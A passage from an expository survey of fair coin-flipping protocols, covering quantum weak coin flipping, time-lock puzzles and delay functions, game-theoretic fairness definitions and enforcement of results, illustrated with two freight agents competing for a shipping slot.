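Kitaev's inequality relates Alice's chance of forcing a 1 to Bob's chance of forcing a 1. In a weakly fair flip, Alice wants a 1 and Bob wants a 0, so the inequality does not rule out a much smaller bias. *Weak coin flipping with small bias* reached a bias of 0.239. Ambainis reached 0.207, as did Spekkens and Rudolph separately. Mochon then reached 0.192 in *Quantum weak coin-flipping with bias of 0.192*. Mochon thought it "not all that improbable" that an arbitrarily small bias was impossible, but proved in 2007 that it can be achieved.

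The proof uses Kitaev's point games, which turn protocol design into a puzzle on graph paper. The game starts with two points, each of weight 1/2, at (0, 1) and (1, 0). Each move rearranges points along horizontal or vertical lines according to fixed rules. For example, a player may always increase a coordinate, and may merge two points on the same line at their weighted average. If the game ends with a single point, Kitaev's method translates the moves back into a protocol, and the point's coordinates are upper limits on the two parties' chances of winning by cheating.

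A very short game moves the point at (0, 1) right to (1, 1) and merges it with the one at (1, 0), leaving a single point at (1, 1/2). This describes a flip in which one party tosses the coin and reports the result. That party can always win by lying, while the other wins half the time. Mochon found games that end as close to (1/2, 1/2) as one likes, but they are extremely long.

Aharonov, Chailloux and colleagues (2014), in *A simpler proof of existence of quantum weak coin flipping*, showed that the protocol takes (1/ε)^O(1/ε) rounds to reach a bias of ε, although it needs only about log(1/ε) qubits. Miller (2019), in *The Impossibility of Efficient Quantum Weak Coin-Flipping*, proved that the number of rounds must grow at least exponentially in 1/√ε. Reducing the bias a hundredfold therefore makes the exponent in this bound ten times as large. By comparison, two agents who trust a hash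 function can get negligible bias in two rounds with Blum's flip and the forfeit rule.

Mochon had proved that suitable protocols exist but had not written them out. *Analytic quantum weak coin flipping protocols with arbitrarily small bias* (2019) gave explicit protocols, but Miller's bound applies to them too.

Penalising cheats who get caught can reduce the number of rounds needed. *Cheat-Penalised Quantum Weak Coin-Flipping* (2025) sets a penalty of 0.01 relative to a prize of 1, which would be a $10 fine on a $1,000 slot. With that penalty, a 24-qubit protocol reduces the bias to 10^−8 in 10^16 rounds. That is far fewer rounds than Miller's bound requires without a penalty, but the flip would still take almost four months at a billion rounds a second. A shorter version takes about 25,000 rounds and has a bias of 0.09. The agents would also need some way to collect the fine.

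Another option is to assume that the cheat's quantum equipment is limited. *Statistically-Secure Bit Commitment and Coin Flipping Protocols Based on Quantum Hardware Assumptions* (2026) builds a commitment on this assumption and uses it in Blum's flip. The bias is at most half the larger of the commitment's hiding and binding errors. But if Alice's opening fails Bob's check, the protocol stops without a result, so the freight agents would still need a forfeit rule to decide who gets the slot.

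## 2000 to 2026: protocols that rely on slow computation

A coin flip can avoid Cleve's bound if a cheater can't compute its default output before it has to decide whether to abort. Goldschlag and Stubblebine first proposed a coin flip along these lines in 1998, according to *Good things come to those who wait* (Bonneau, Bünz and colleagues, 2025).

The computation has to be slow for everyone, including a company with thousands of processors. The agents therefore need a delay function, which takes a known minimum time to compute however many processors work on it. Searching for a lost password doesn't qualify, because a thousand processors can each try a thousandth of the candidates.

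### Repeated squaring

The usual candidate for a slow computation is repeated squaring, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed in 1996. It starts with a number g and a modulus N, the product of two large primes, p and q. The first step is to square g and keep the remainder on division by N. Each later step does the same to the previous remainder, for m squarings in total. The result is g^(2^m) mod N. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra processors barely speed up the computation.

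Anyone who knows p and q can take a shortcut. Adding a multiple of φ = (p − 1)(q − 1) to the exponent of g doesn't change the result, so they can replace the exponent 2^m with its remainder when divided by φ. For example, if p = 11, q = 23, g = 2 and m = 10, then N = 253, and the ten squarings give 4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202 and 71. The shortcut uses φ = 220. Since 2^10 = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 144 when divided by 220, computing 2^144 mod 253 also gives 71.

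The shortcut saves nothing with numbers this small. But if m is 600 million and N has 2,048 bits, the shortcut takes a few thousand multiplications. On a processor that squares a million times a second, someone who knows the primes needs a few milliseconds, while everyone else needs ten minutes.

A time-lock puzzle uses this gap to lock a message for a limited time. The sender XORs the message with g^(2^m) mod N and publishes the result with g, N and m. The receiver can read the message after m squarings, whether or not the sender cooperates.

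An ordinary puzzle could contain nonsense, and the receiver would find out only after solving it. *Timed Commitments* (Boneh and Naor, 2000) removed this risk by requiring the sender to convince the receiver at the outset that the commitment can be forced open. The receiver can force open a (T, t, ε) timed commitment in time T. Anyone who has spent less than a shorter time t, on any feasible number of processors, can tell the hidden string from a random one with an advantage of at most ε.

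The sender does this with a list of checkpoints: g^2, g^4, g^16, g^256 and so on, up to g^(2^m), where m = 2^k. Each exponent is the square of the one before, and the sender proves this for each step without revealing the shortcut. With k = 30, the receiver checks 30 proofs instead of doing about a billion squarings. However, the checkpoints make the commitment easier to open, because the second-to-last one is already halfway along the chain.

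Boneh and Naor estimate that the receiver's checks take at most about 1,000 exponentiations to keep the sender's chance of passing them with a false list around 2^−70. At a million multiplications a second, that could take two or three seconds, which matters if the flip has a ten-second deadline.

### A flip with two puzzles

Freitag, Komargodski and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Malleable Time-Lock Puzzles and Applications*, skip the proof at the start and let the receiver deal with bad puzzles later. Their coin flip works for any number of parties. For the two freight agents, with a ten-second deadline and puzzles that take ten minutes, it goes like this:

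1. At an agreed time, each agent picks a random bit, locks it in a puzzle and sends the puzzle to the other.
2. Each agent accepts the other's puzzle only if it arrives within ten seconds. If none arrives, the missing bit counts as 0.
3. After the deadline, each agent opens its puzzle by sending the bit and the random numbers it used to make the puzzle. The other agent makes the puzzle again from these and checks that it matches.
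4. If one agent refuses to open, the other spends ten minutes solving its puzzle. A puzzle with no valid solution counts as 0.
5. Both agents take the XOR of the two bits. A gets the slot on a 1 and B on a 0.

If both agents are honest, they learn the result just after the deadline and neither has to solve a puzzle. If A has lost and goes silent, B solves the puzzle and gets the same result ten minutes later. A can't lose on purpose by going silent either, so the protocol is strongly fair as long as neither agent can solve a puzzle within ten seconds.

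The basic puzzle has a flaw that would let A win without solving anything. Because the message is XORed with a number, flipping the last bit of B's puzzle produces a valid puzzle for the opposite bit. A can wait for B's puzzle, flip its last bit and send the result back as its own. The XOR of the two players' bits is then always 1, even though A knows neither bit.

To prevent this, Freitag and colleagues lock a random string r in the puzzle along with the bit. The sender hashes the bit and r together and uses the output for every random choice in constructing the puzzle. Anyone who opens the puzzle can repeat the construction and reject the puzzle if the result doesn't match. To make a valid altered puzzle, A would need to know r. Unaltered copies still pass this check, so the agents must also reject any puzzle identical to their own.

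Two agents can also flip a coin with a single puzzle. A locks its bit in a puzzle, B replies within the deadline with an unhidden bit, and A opens the puzzle. This is Blum's flip with a commitment that B can force open. Copying is no longer a problem, because A sends its puzzle first and B's bit is unhidden.

### The step of Cleve's proof that fails

In the two-puzzle flip, let a and b be the agents' bits, and suppose that A's puzzle arrives first. The default outputs are then:

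| Latest message | A's default | B's default | Chance of a match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | a | b | 1/2 |
| A's puzzle | a | a XOR b | 1/2 |
| B's puzzle | a XOR b | a XOR b | 1 |
| Both openings | a XOR b | a XOR b | 1 |

The chance of a match still rises from 1/2 to 1, entirely because of B's puzzle. In Cleve's attack, a cheating B would send its puzzle if a XOR b is 0 and send nothing more otherwise, which would give it the slot with probability 3/4.

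But B has to solve A's puzzle to compute a XOR b. That takes ten minutes, and B has ten seconds to decide whether to send its own puzzle. B's default output is fixed as soon as A's puzzle arrives, but B can't compute it before the deadline. If B decides without knowing it, A's output is a fair bit whether or not B sends its puzzle. When the agents open their puzzles, B knows the result, but going silent no longer changes A's output.

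### How long the puzzle must take

Suppose an honest agent needs time T to solve a puzzle, the window for replies is D, and a cheater is S times as fast as the honest agent. The flip is safe if T/S is greater than D. With T = 600 seconds and D = 10 seconds, S must be less than 60. A cheater that is 50 times as fast finishes after 12 seconds, which is too late, but one that is 75 times as fast finishes after 8 seconds and can choose its bit so that it always wins.

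In the majority and secret-round protocols, the bias shrinks gradually as the agents add rounds. A puzzle flip has almost no bias if the cheater's solving speed is below a certain threshold, and the largest possible bias if it is above. The cheating also leaves no trace, because a B that solved A's puzzle in eight seconds sends the same kind of message as an honest B. The table shows the minimum time the puzzle must take an honest agent, for different windows and cheats.

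| Window for replies | Cheat 10 times as fast | 60 times as fast | 1,000 times as fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 second | 10 seconds | 1 minute | 17 minutes |
| 10 seconds | 1 min 40 s | 10 minutes | 2 h 47 min |
| 1 minute | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 16 h 40 min |

The window therefore matters as much as the hardware. It has to cover the slowest delivery of an honest message, the time it takes to make a puzzle, and any difference between the agents' clocks, or honest puzzles may be rejected. A wrong clock forces the agents to choose a longer window, but it doesn't directly help a cheat, because A can start its own timer when it sends its puzzle. In the one-puzzle version, B replies when A's puzzle arrives, so the clocks don't have to agree and the window only needs to cover one round trip.

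Unequal hardware is a limited problem because only B would solve A's puzzle, either early to cheat or later because A refuses to open. A's own speed therefore doesn't matter for this puzzle. The risk depends on how much faster B is than it admits. Suppose B says that it can do a million squarings a second and can wait up to three hours for the result. A can then make a puzzle with 10.8 billion squarings, which is safe in a ten-second window unless B is at least 1,080 times as fast as it claims. However, A can keep B waiting for three hours by refusing to open.

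Hardware speeds are hard to predict over long periods. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner posted a puzzle meant to take 35 years to open. Bonneau and colleagues note that somebody opened it 20 years later, after only about three years of computation. The freight agents need to estimate only what hardware exists today and what the other company would pay for it.

Shang (2026), in *Economic Security of VDF-Based Randomness Beacons*, models an attacker who buys faster hardware if the expected rewards justify it. The attacker's best strategy is to attack whenever the reward exceeds a threshold, and the delay must be long enough to make attacks unprofitable. Using cloud prices, hardware benchmarks and data on what attackers can earn on blockchains, Shang finds that many proposed delays of a few seconds are too short under plausible conditions. In the freight example, full control of a flip is worth $500,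 so a company that flips for 200 slots a year could gain up to $100,000 a year by cheating, enough to buy a good deal of faster hardware.

Careless programming can also make the window useless. *Peeking Into the Future* (2025) points out that many implementations send the next round's messages before the current round ends. Suppose A opens its puzzle as soon as B's arrives, two seconds into the window. If A's program lets B replace its first puzzle until the deadline, B can read A's bit and send a new puzzle that wins. A can prevent this by accepting only B's first puzzle.

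Late messages are harder to handle. If an honest B's puzzle arrives after 10.1 seconds, A counts B's bit as 0, while B thinks it has taken part normally. The two then disagree about the result half the time. A dishonest B can also claim that A's puzzle was late. A public board like the one Chung and colleagues assume would settle these disputes, though such boards usually need an honest majority among the computers that run them. Bonneau and colleagues think relying on one may still be reasonable, because computers that tamper with a board can usually be identified, whereas a biased coin is hard to detect.

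Bonneau and colleagues know of no protocol based on delay functions that works without a known limit on delivery times. If a cheater can delay honest participants' messages for as long as it likes, the window for accepting them has to stay open, which gives the cheater time to solve any puzzle.

Physics can impose a delay that a faster processor can't shorten. *Composable security in relativistic quantum cryptography* (2017) proves that two parties can flip an unbiased coin using ordinary messages and a channel with a guaranteed delay. Alice can't retract her bit once she sends it, and Bob can't read it until it arrives. If Alice can stop the bit on the way, the same protocol gives only an unfair flip. Light takes ten seconds to travel three million kilometres, about eight times the distance to the Moon, so on Earth such delays last only a fraction of a second.

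### Beacons built from delay functions

The two-puzzle method takes much more computation in large groups, because the honest members may have to solve a separate puzzle for everyone who refuses to open. Unicorn, which Lenstra and Wesolowski introduced in 2015, needs only one slow computation. Everyone publishes a random string before a deadline. A hash function combines the strings, and a delay function turns the result into the final random value.

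The last participant to publish can see all the other strings before choosing its own, but it can't tell which choice would win, because computing the result for even one takes longer than the time left. If a participant can compute the result before the deadline and has k processors, it can test k strings at once and win a single coin flip with probability 1 − 2^−k.

With Unicorn, nobody learns the result until the delay has passed, even if everyone is honest. The freight agents would always wait ten minutes, whereas with puzzles they would wait only if somebody refused to open their commitment. A later beacon called Bicorn combines the two approaches. Its participants open their commitments immediately if they all cooperate, and otherwise recover the missing values with a single slow computation.

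In 2018, Boneh, Bonneau, Bünz and Fisch defined verifiable delay functions, which are slow to compute but quick to check, so a beacon's users don't all have to repeat the slow computation. Wesolowski's version for repeated squaring uses a random prime ℓ, chosen after the result y = g^(2^m) mod N is fixed. Whoever computed y divides 2^m by ℓ and publishes π, which is g raised to the quotient. Anyone can then check that π^ℓ times g raised to the remainder equals y.

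In the earlier example, y = 71 and 2^10 = 1,024. If ℓ = 7, dividing 1,024 by 7 gives a quotient of 146 and a remainder of 2, so π = 2^146 mod 253 = 31. The check computes 31^7 · 2^2 mod 253, which is 71, the same as y. With 600 million squarings and a prime of about 128 bits, the check would still take only a few hundred multiplications.

The maker of a time-lock puzzle knows p and q, but nobody may know them in a beacon, because anyone who did could use the shortcut to learn the result early. The participants therefore have to either trust that whoever generated N destroyed the primes or use class groups, which are number systems that allow repeated squaring without secret primes. Freitag and colleagues describe the assumptions behind class groups as less standard than those behind products of primes.

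*Cornucopia* (Christ, Choi and Bonneau, 2024) reduces the number of messages that everyone has to read. A coordinator condenses all the contributions into one short value, and each participant gets a proof that its contribution is included. The coordinator can stop the beacon from working, but it can't predict the output if at least one participant is honest.

### Why escaping Cleve's bound requires a delay function

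Unicorn and the puzzle protocols show that delay functions are enough to avoid Cleve's bound. Bonneau and colleagues proved in 2025 that delay functions are also necessary when the cheater is limited by computing time.

Their delay function consists of a procedure for setting public parameters, a procedure for sampling inputs, and a function that is feasible to compute. An attacker can study the parameters for any feasible length of time before seeing an input. It then has parallel time t (t steps on any feasible number of processors) to find the output. The function is a proper delay function if the attacker's chance of success is negligible, and a weak one if the attacker fails noticeably often, say at least once in a thousand attempts.

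The theorem concerns r-round protocols in which honest parties' outputs match with probability at least 1/2 + ε. A cheating party can compute for parallel time t in each round, and for any feasible time after the messages stop. If no such party can achieve a bias of ε/(10r), the protocol contains a weak delay function for time t. For a two-round flip in which honest agents always agree, this threshold is 1/40, or 2.5 percentage points. Cleve's bound for two rounds is 1/18, or about 5.6 percentage points.

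The proof uses the contrapositive of Cleve's argument. An agent's default output in a given round is a function of the messages so far and the agent's private data. If a cheat could compute all these functions within time t and almost never make a mistake, it could carry out every one of Cleve's attacks, and at least one of them would achieve a bias close to ε/(4r + 1), which is more than ε/(10r). So if the protocol's bias is smaller than ε/(10r), at least one of these functions cannot be computed reliably within time t, and that function is the delay function. Anyone can sample inputs for it by running both sides of the protocol honestly up to that function's round.

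In the puzzle flip, the slow function takes A's puzzle and B's bit, and returns a XOR b. It is only a weak delay function, because a blind guess is right half the time. Requiring the answers to 100 separate puzzles at once should reduce the chance of guessing them all to 2^−100. To prove that this works in general, Bonneau and colleagues show how to turn any fast attack on the combined function into a fast attack on a single copy. The single-copy attacker runs the combined attack many times and keeps a correct answer, but it needs a way to recognise one without computing the function again, which would take too long.

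They solve this by including every intermediate value of the computation in the output, along with the answer. An attacker with enough processors can then check all the steps in parallel, so checking takes constant time however long the computation is. The combined function is therefore a proper delay function, and its delay is shorter than the original by only that constant.

The paper also proves the converse. Given a delay function, any number of parties can run a beacon with negligible bias, even if all but one cheat. Each party broadcasts an input before the deadline, everyone evaluates the delay function on all the inputs, and the hash of the answers is the random value. The proof assumes that messages arrive on time, that everyone knows everyone else's signature keys, and that the hash function behaves like a random function. With n parties, the broadcasts take n rounds, which must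 all fit into the window.

Together, the two theorems show that a two-party flip yields a delay function even if it does only somewhat better than Cleve's bound and the agents agree only slightly more often than chance. That delay function then gives a beacon with negligible bias and full agreement for any number of parties.

The assumption that the hash function is random doesn't hold for any real function. Freitag and colleagues had a protocol that avoided this assumption but needed several others, including an unusual kind of collision-resistant hash function. In *Fair Multiparty Coin Tossing from Minimal Assumptions*, Ball, Christ and colleagues (2026) proved that delay functions alone are enough for n parties to flip a fair coin when up to n − 1 of them cheat. Their proof is in the plain model, where hash functions can't be treated as ideal. Fair coin flipping without an honest majority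 is therefore possible against cheats with limited time exactly when delay functions exist.

### Whether delay functions exist

Nobody has proved that the functions these protocols use take as long to compute as the protocols assume. Computer scientists have proved that, for any time limit, some functions take longer to compute, but this means only that a faster program must get some inputs wrong. It could still be right on most inputs, which would be enough to cheat in most flips. Bonneau and colleagues also know of no function that is feasible to compute but has been proved hard to compute in limited time with any feasible number of processors.

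The evidence that repeated squaring is hard to speed up is that attempts to do so have achieved little. Boneh and Naor knew of parallel methods for computing powers modulo N, but these either gave small speed-ups or needed more processors than it would take to factor N. Later work, which Freitag and colleagues mention, linked the difficulty of speeding up squaring to that of factoring, but only for restricted classes of algorithms. Anyone who factors N can skip the delay, and a large enough quantum computer could factor it.

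The freight agents are less exposed to that threat than a public beacon is. Each can generate a new N for every flip, so the other has only ten seconds to factor it. If a beacon uses the same N for years, an attacker has years to factor it and can then compute every later value without waiting.

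## 2018 to 2026: fairness when each side only wants to win

Delay functions get around Cleve's theorem by keeping a cheater from learning the result in time to act on it. Two agents who both want the slot can instead settle for weak fairness, which is simpler to achieve, as in Blum's flip with the forfeit rule. Most cryptographers ignored this guarantee until 2018, when Chung and colleagues defined it for any number of parties.

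In this model, each party prefers one of the two results and gets a payoff of 1 if the coin lands that way and 0 if it doesn't, so everyone expects 1/2 in an honest flip. A protocol has maximin fairness if an honest party can still expect 1/2, minus a negligible amount, when everyone else colludes against it. It has cooperative-strategy-proof (CSP) fairness if no coalition can noticeably raise its members' total expected payoff. A third definition, based on strong Nash equilibrium, only rules out cheating that benefits every member of the coalition.

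When two agents want opposite results, all three definitions are equivalent, because the agents' payoffs always add up to 1 and A can gain only what B loses. Blum's flip with the forfeit rule satisfies all three. If the slot is worth $1,000, an honest B can expect at least $500 on average, whatever A does. Cleve's theorem still applies to this flip, so a cheater can bias the result, but only toward its own loss.

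This works only if the agents know they want opposite results, they agree on who aborted, and the forfeit takes effect.

### When an agent wants to lose

Suppose A's owner has an insurance policy that pays $1,500 if its container misses tonight's ship. A then gets $1,000 if it wins the flip and $1,500 if it loses. An honest flip would give A $1,250 on average, but it can guarantee $1,500 by going silent and losing the flip. B isn't harmed, because it gets the slot, but the insurer pays $1,500 every time instead of the $750 it expected to pay on average.

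If the carrier adds a charge that makes the slot worth less than nothing, each agent wants the other to take it. The agents still want opposite results, but the forfeit rule now favors whoever quits. A never sends its commitment, so B gets the unwanted slot every time. The agents could fix this by reversing the rule, so that whoever goes silent has to take the slot. But to choose the right rule, they need to know before the flip which result each of them wants.

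The secret-round protocol and the puzzle flips avoid this problem because they limit bias in both directions. They are a better choice if either agent might have a hidden reason to lose and a third party would be harmed as a result.

### When a message goes missing

Even two honest agents can end up in a dispute if the network loses a message. The outcome depends on which message it was:

| Lost message | What A concludes | What B concludes | How often both claim the slot |
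| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A's commitment | B never replied, so A wins | A never committed, so B wins | Always |
| B's bit | B never replied, so A wins | A never opened, so B wins | Always |
| A's opening | The XOR decides | A never opened, so B wins | Half the time |

A dishonest agent can exploit this. If A opens its commitment and wins, B can say that the opening never arrived. A's signature on the opening proves that A wrote it, but not that B received it in time. A could ask B for a receipt, but B can refuse to send one, and a receipt can also get lost.

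Chung and colleagues assume a public board, which would settle these disputes. The computers that run it only record messages and never choose a bit. However, if B can keep A's opening off the board until the deadline, A forfeits and B gets the slot for certain, which raises B's expected value by $500. The best defence is a long deadline. Unlike a time-lock puzzle, a good hash commitment is as safe after an hour as after ten seconds. If the ship sails tonight, the agents can easily allow an hour for each message.

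### When the forfeit has no effect

The definitions assume that whoever wins the flip gets the prize. If the carrier ignores the result, A can lose or forfeit the flip and still fight for the slot. In an evenly matched fight that costs each side $200, each agent expects to net $300. If only A fights after losing the flip, A expects $650 overall and B expects $150. If both agents fight after losing, every flip ends in a fight and each expects $300, the same as if they had never flipped.

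### Two against one

With three parties, the definitions no longer coincide. Suppose a third agent, C, has goods packed in B's container and so also wants B to get the slot. B and C prefer a 0, and A prefers a 1. Chung and colleagues give a CSP-fair protocol for groups like this, in which only one party disagrees with the rest:

1. All three publish commitments to random bits.
2. A opens its commitment. If it refuses, the others leave its bit out.
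3. B and C open theirs. If either refuses, A gets the slot.
4. Otherwise, the XOR of the opened bits decides.

The commitments must be of a kind that no party can copy or alter to make its own. No coalition of one or two parties can then raise its total payoff:

| Cheats | Why they gain nothing |
| --- | --- |
| A | It must open or refuse before it sees the other bits, so the result is random either way |
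| B, C or both | They can only abort, which gives the slot to A |
| A with B, or A with C | Exactly one of them gets the result it wants, so their total is always 1 |

With three parties, A and B could also run Blum's flip while C watches. But if a fourth agent, D, wants the same outcome as B and C, then C and D can pay A to lose the flip, which raises the total payoff of A, C and D from 1.5 to 2. In the protocol above, paying A wouldn't help them because B's own random bit keeps the result random.

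CSP fairness doesn't protect C from its own ally, though. If B refuses to open, A gets the slot and C's payoff falls from 1/2 to 0. When all payoffs are equal, A can't pay B enough to do this and still gain. But suppose the slot is worth $1,000 to A and only $600 to B. In an honest flip, A expects $500 and B $300. If A pays B $400 to stay silent, A gets $600 and B gets $400, so both gain $100 at C's expense.

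B could also threaten to abort unless C pays it. Wu, Asharov and Shi point out in *A Complete Characterization of Game-Theoretically Fair, Multi-Party Coin Toss* (2022) that CSP fairness doesn't rule out threats like this, which would also hurt the party that carries them out. In a flip between A and B alone, such a threat is pointless, because anything that makes A lose the slot gives it to B.

### Why C can't have a stronger guarantee

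Maximin fairness would protect C, and it is easy to achieve if cheaters can abort but not lie. In that case, A can toss a coin and announce the result, and B gets the slot if A stays silent. B and C send no messages, so neither can harm the other. In practice, though, A could lie about the coin, and Chung and colleagues proved that no protocol achieves maximin fairness for these three parties if any two of them may cheat and lie.

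The proof starts by assuming that such a protocol exists. A could choose its private random numbers instead of drawing them at random. No choice can noticeably favor A, since that would harm B and C. The result is a fair coin when averaged over all of A's choices, so almost none of them can noticeably favor B either.

Suppose A draws its numbers honestly but shares them with one of the others. For any fixed set of A's numbers, the protocol is in effect a two-party flip between B and C, and Cleve's argument shows that one of them can cheat. If it is B, then at some round i B uses what it knows, including A's numbers, to decide whether to abort at once or in the next round, which biases C's output.

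If the bias favors A, it harms C, so the protocol isn't maximin fair. If it favors B, a second cheater can do the reverse, aborting at once whenever the first would wait and waiting whenever the first would abort. Together, the two cheaters do exactly what two simpler ones would do, one that always aborts in round i and one that always aborts in the next round. B can carry out either simpler attack alone. Neither can noticeably bias the result, because a bias in one direction would harm A and a bias in the other would harm C. The original two cheaters' biases therefore cancel out, apart from a negligible amount, so if the first favors B, the second favors A by as much and harms C.

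### How large a coalition a group can withstand

When each side has at least two supporters, maximin fairness is impossible against coalitions of all but one party, even if the only way to cheat is to abort. Chung and colleagues prove this by splitting the group into two halves that each contain supporters of both results. Any bias that one half causes then harms somebody in the other half, so a maximin-fair protocol would give the two halves a strongly fair flip, which Cleve proved impossible. A longer proof shows that CSP fairness is impossible in this case too.

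Wu and colleagues asked what happens if the coalition is a majority but doesn't include everyone except one party. They found the exact limit for CSP fairness, assuming oblivious transfer. If m parties prefer one result and s prefer the other, with m at least as large as s and at least three parties in total, the largest coalition that a protocol can withstand is:

| Sizes of the two camps | Largest coalition |
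| --- | --- |
| m ≥ 2.5s | m − ⌊s/2⌋ |
| m = s, both odd | m + 1 |
| All other cases | ⌊2m/3 − s/6⌋ + ⌈s/2⌉ |

Here ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and ⌈ ⌉ rounding up. For 100 parties, the limits are as follows:

| Split | Largest coalition |
| --- | --- |
| 1 against 99 | 99 |
| 10 against 90 | 85 |
| 20 against 80 | 70 |
| 40 against 60 | 53 |
| 50 against 50 | 50 |

Strong fairness is possible only against coalitions of up to 49 parties, however the parties are divided between the two sides. The gain from CSP fairness is therefore large when one side is much bigger than the other and almost zero when the sides are equal.

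Suppose 20 agents want A to get the slot and 80 want B to. In Wu and colleagues' protocol, each camp creates a random bit by secret sharing among its members. Any 11 members of A's camp can reconstruct that camp's bit, and any 61 members of B's camp can reconstruct theirs. Once both bits are fixed, A's camp reveals its bit, which counts as 0 if too few members cooperate. B's camp then reveals its bit. If it fails to, A gets the slot. Otherwise, the XOR of the two bits decides who gets it.

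A coalition needs 11 members of A's camp to control that camp's bit, or 10 to block it. In B's camp, it needs 61 to control the bit and 20 to block it. With 70 members in total, it has no way to gain:

- It can't control both bits, because that takes 72 members.
- If it controls the bit of B's camp, it has at most 9 members in A's camp, one too few to block that camp's bit.
- If it can block the bit of B's camp, it has at least 20 members there. A's camp has only 20 members in all, so the coalition as a whole doesn't benefit from giving A the slot.

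A coalition of 71 could have 61 members in B's camp and 10 in A's. It would set the bit for B's camp to 0 and wait until the honest members of A's camp revealed their shares. If the bit for A's camp was 1, the coalition would block it, making it count as 0. B would then get the slot every time, and the coalition's total expected payoff would rise from 35.5 to 61. No other protocol can prevent this either, since Wu and colleagues proved that their limits hold even if cheaters can only abort.

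A group with a cheating majority also can't vote on who has aborted, because the cheaters would accuse honest members. The full protocol therefore creates the shares with a secure computation that either succeeds or identifies a cheater to all the honest members, who then exclude that cheater and try again.

Limiting the size of coalitions helps much less with maximin fairness. When each side has at least two supporters, Wu and colleagues' protocol withstands only coalitions of less than half the group. With ten parties, it withstands up to four cheats, or five if only one party disagrees with the rest.

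These limits apply when the parties divide into two camps. If every agent wants the slot for itself, they can hold a knockout tournament of Blum's flips. With four agents, an honest agent wins each of its two flips with probability at least 1/2, so it gets the slot with probability at least 1/4 even if the other three collude. Chung and colleagues note that some blockchain lotteries already use this method and that it meets both the maximin and CSP definitions.

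### Unequal odds and unequal stakes

Two agents with unequal claims can use a weighted coin with the same forfeit rule. To give A nine-to-one odds, A commits to a random digit, B replies with another, and A gets the slot unless the last digit of their sum is 0. *Game-Theoretically Fair Distributed Sampling* (Thyagarajan, Wu and Soni, 2024) extends the theory for larger groups to cover unequal odds and coins with more than two sides.

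The $400 side payment was possible because the slot was worth more to A than to B, whereas in the model everyone has the same stake. In *Game-Theoretically Fair Coin Toss with Arbitrary Preferences*, Zhang and Wu (2025) let each party assign any value to each result. They reduce this to the case where every party's values add up to the same total.

To see why this can work, suppose C gets $300 if B wins and $100 if A wins. Adding $300 to both amounts gives $600 and $400 without changing C's incentives. C's two amounts now add up to $1,000, just like A's $1,000 for winning and $0 for losing.

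Zhang and Wu give one protocol that withstands coalitions containing a majority of the parties, and another that withstands coalitions holding a majority of the total value at stake. They also prove that these protocols are close to the best possible for a two-sided coin. A limit based on value may suit software agents better than one based on the number of parties, because an owner can create more agents more easily than it can obtain more valuable goods, such as cargo.

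### Private preferences

These protocols for larger groups all use the parties' preferences to decide who opens first and who loses after an abort. If the parties keep their preferences private, they can lie about them. Chung and colleagues proved that with three or more parties and private preferences, no protocol can satisfy even their weakest definition of fairness against malicious cheats.

*Game-Theoretically Fair Distributed Coin Tossing With Private Preferences* (Branco, Soni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five parties, three of whom collude. Two of the colluders want a 0 and one wants a 1, so together they prefer a 0, but they report that one wants a 0 and two want a 1. Three out of five is a majority, so by Cleve's theorem they can bias the coin in some direction. A protocol that is fair for the reported preferences prevents them from biasing it toward 1, so they must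 be able to bias it toward 0, the outcome they prefer.

To rule this out, Branco and colleagues add a certifying authority. Before the flip, each party tells the authority which result it prefers and receives a signed certificate of that preference. The authority publishes only how many parties prefer each result. Without these totals, some members of a coalition could withhold their certificates so that the rest appeared to want the opposite result. During the flip, the parties use random names and an anonymous channel, so nobody can tell who holds which preference. For a two-sided coin, the protocol withstands coalitions as large as Wu and colleagues' protocol does when preferences are public.

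A party can still lie to the authority, but only before it learns anything about the others' preferences. In some settings the authority, such as a regulator, can also check what it is told. Branco and colleagues conjecture that no meaningful form of fairness is possible here unless the parties learn something about the totals.

The authority is a trusted third party, which the freight agents don't have. But the parties need it only once, and can then flip as many coins as they like without it. Two agents openly competing for the same slot rarely need an authority, because each already knows what the other wants.

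### Unlimited computing power

The weaker definitions don't help against cheaters with unlimited computing power. For two agents, this follows from the older result that one side can always force a win. For larger groups, Liu-Zhang, Masserova and colleagues (2026) proved in *Game Theory Does Not Always Help* that no protocol is fair in the game-theoretic sense if half or more of the parties may be such cheaters, even with a broadcast channel. The only exception is a group of four in which three want the same result.

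For the 100 agents split 20 against 80, this reduces the largest coalition they can withstand from 70 to 49, the same as for strong fairness. Withstanding a coalition of 50 to 70 depends entirely on there being computations that the cheats can't do.

Liu-Zhang and colleagues also studied larger groups without a broadcast channel. In these groups, fairness is impossible once a third or more of the parties may cheat, even if the cheaters have limited computing power. The only exception is a group of six in which five want the same result. The 100 agents can therefore withstand at most 33 cheaters if they have only private lines.

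## Making the loser hand over the prize

Every protocol so far only produces a bit, which doesn't transfer the prize to the winner. Suppose the carrier has provisionally booked the slot in A's name and A loses the flip. B then has proof that it won, but A still has the slot. Strong fairness stops A from biasing the result, but A can still ignore it. Political scientists have long studied the same problem between states, which have no court above them to enforce a result.

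### Lotteries instead of wars

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when both could avoid the damage of war by agreeing on how to divide the prize. He gave three possible reasons for war between rational states, one of which is that some prizes, such as a throne, can't be divided. He found this reason the least convincing of the three, because states can usually pay each other, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families, for example, have apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

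In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) generalized the point about lotteries. If A would win a war with probability p, and war destroys a fraction d of the prize, then war is worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. A lottery with the same odds is worth p to A and 1 − p to B. With p = 0.6 and d = 0.2, A gets 0.6 instead of 0.48, and B gets 0.4 instead of 0.32. Both sides prefer such a lottery to any costly war, so indivisible stakes can't explain war by themselves.

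The loser may not accept the result. Once B has lost the draw, it gets nothing from peace, while war is still worth 0.32 to it. If B will fight anyway, the lottery achieves nothing. Powell therefore classed indivisible stakes as a commitment problem and compared the lottery to arbitration, which saves legal costs only if the losing party can't go to court afterwards.

### An experiment with a binding flip

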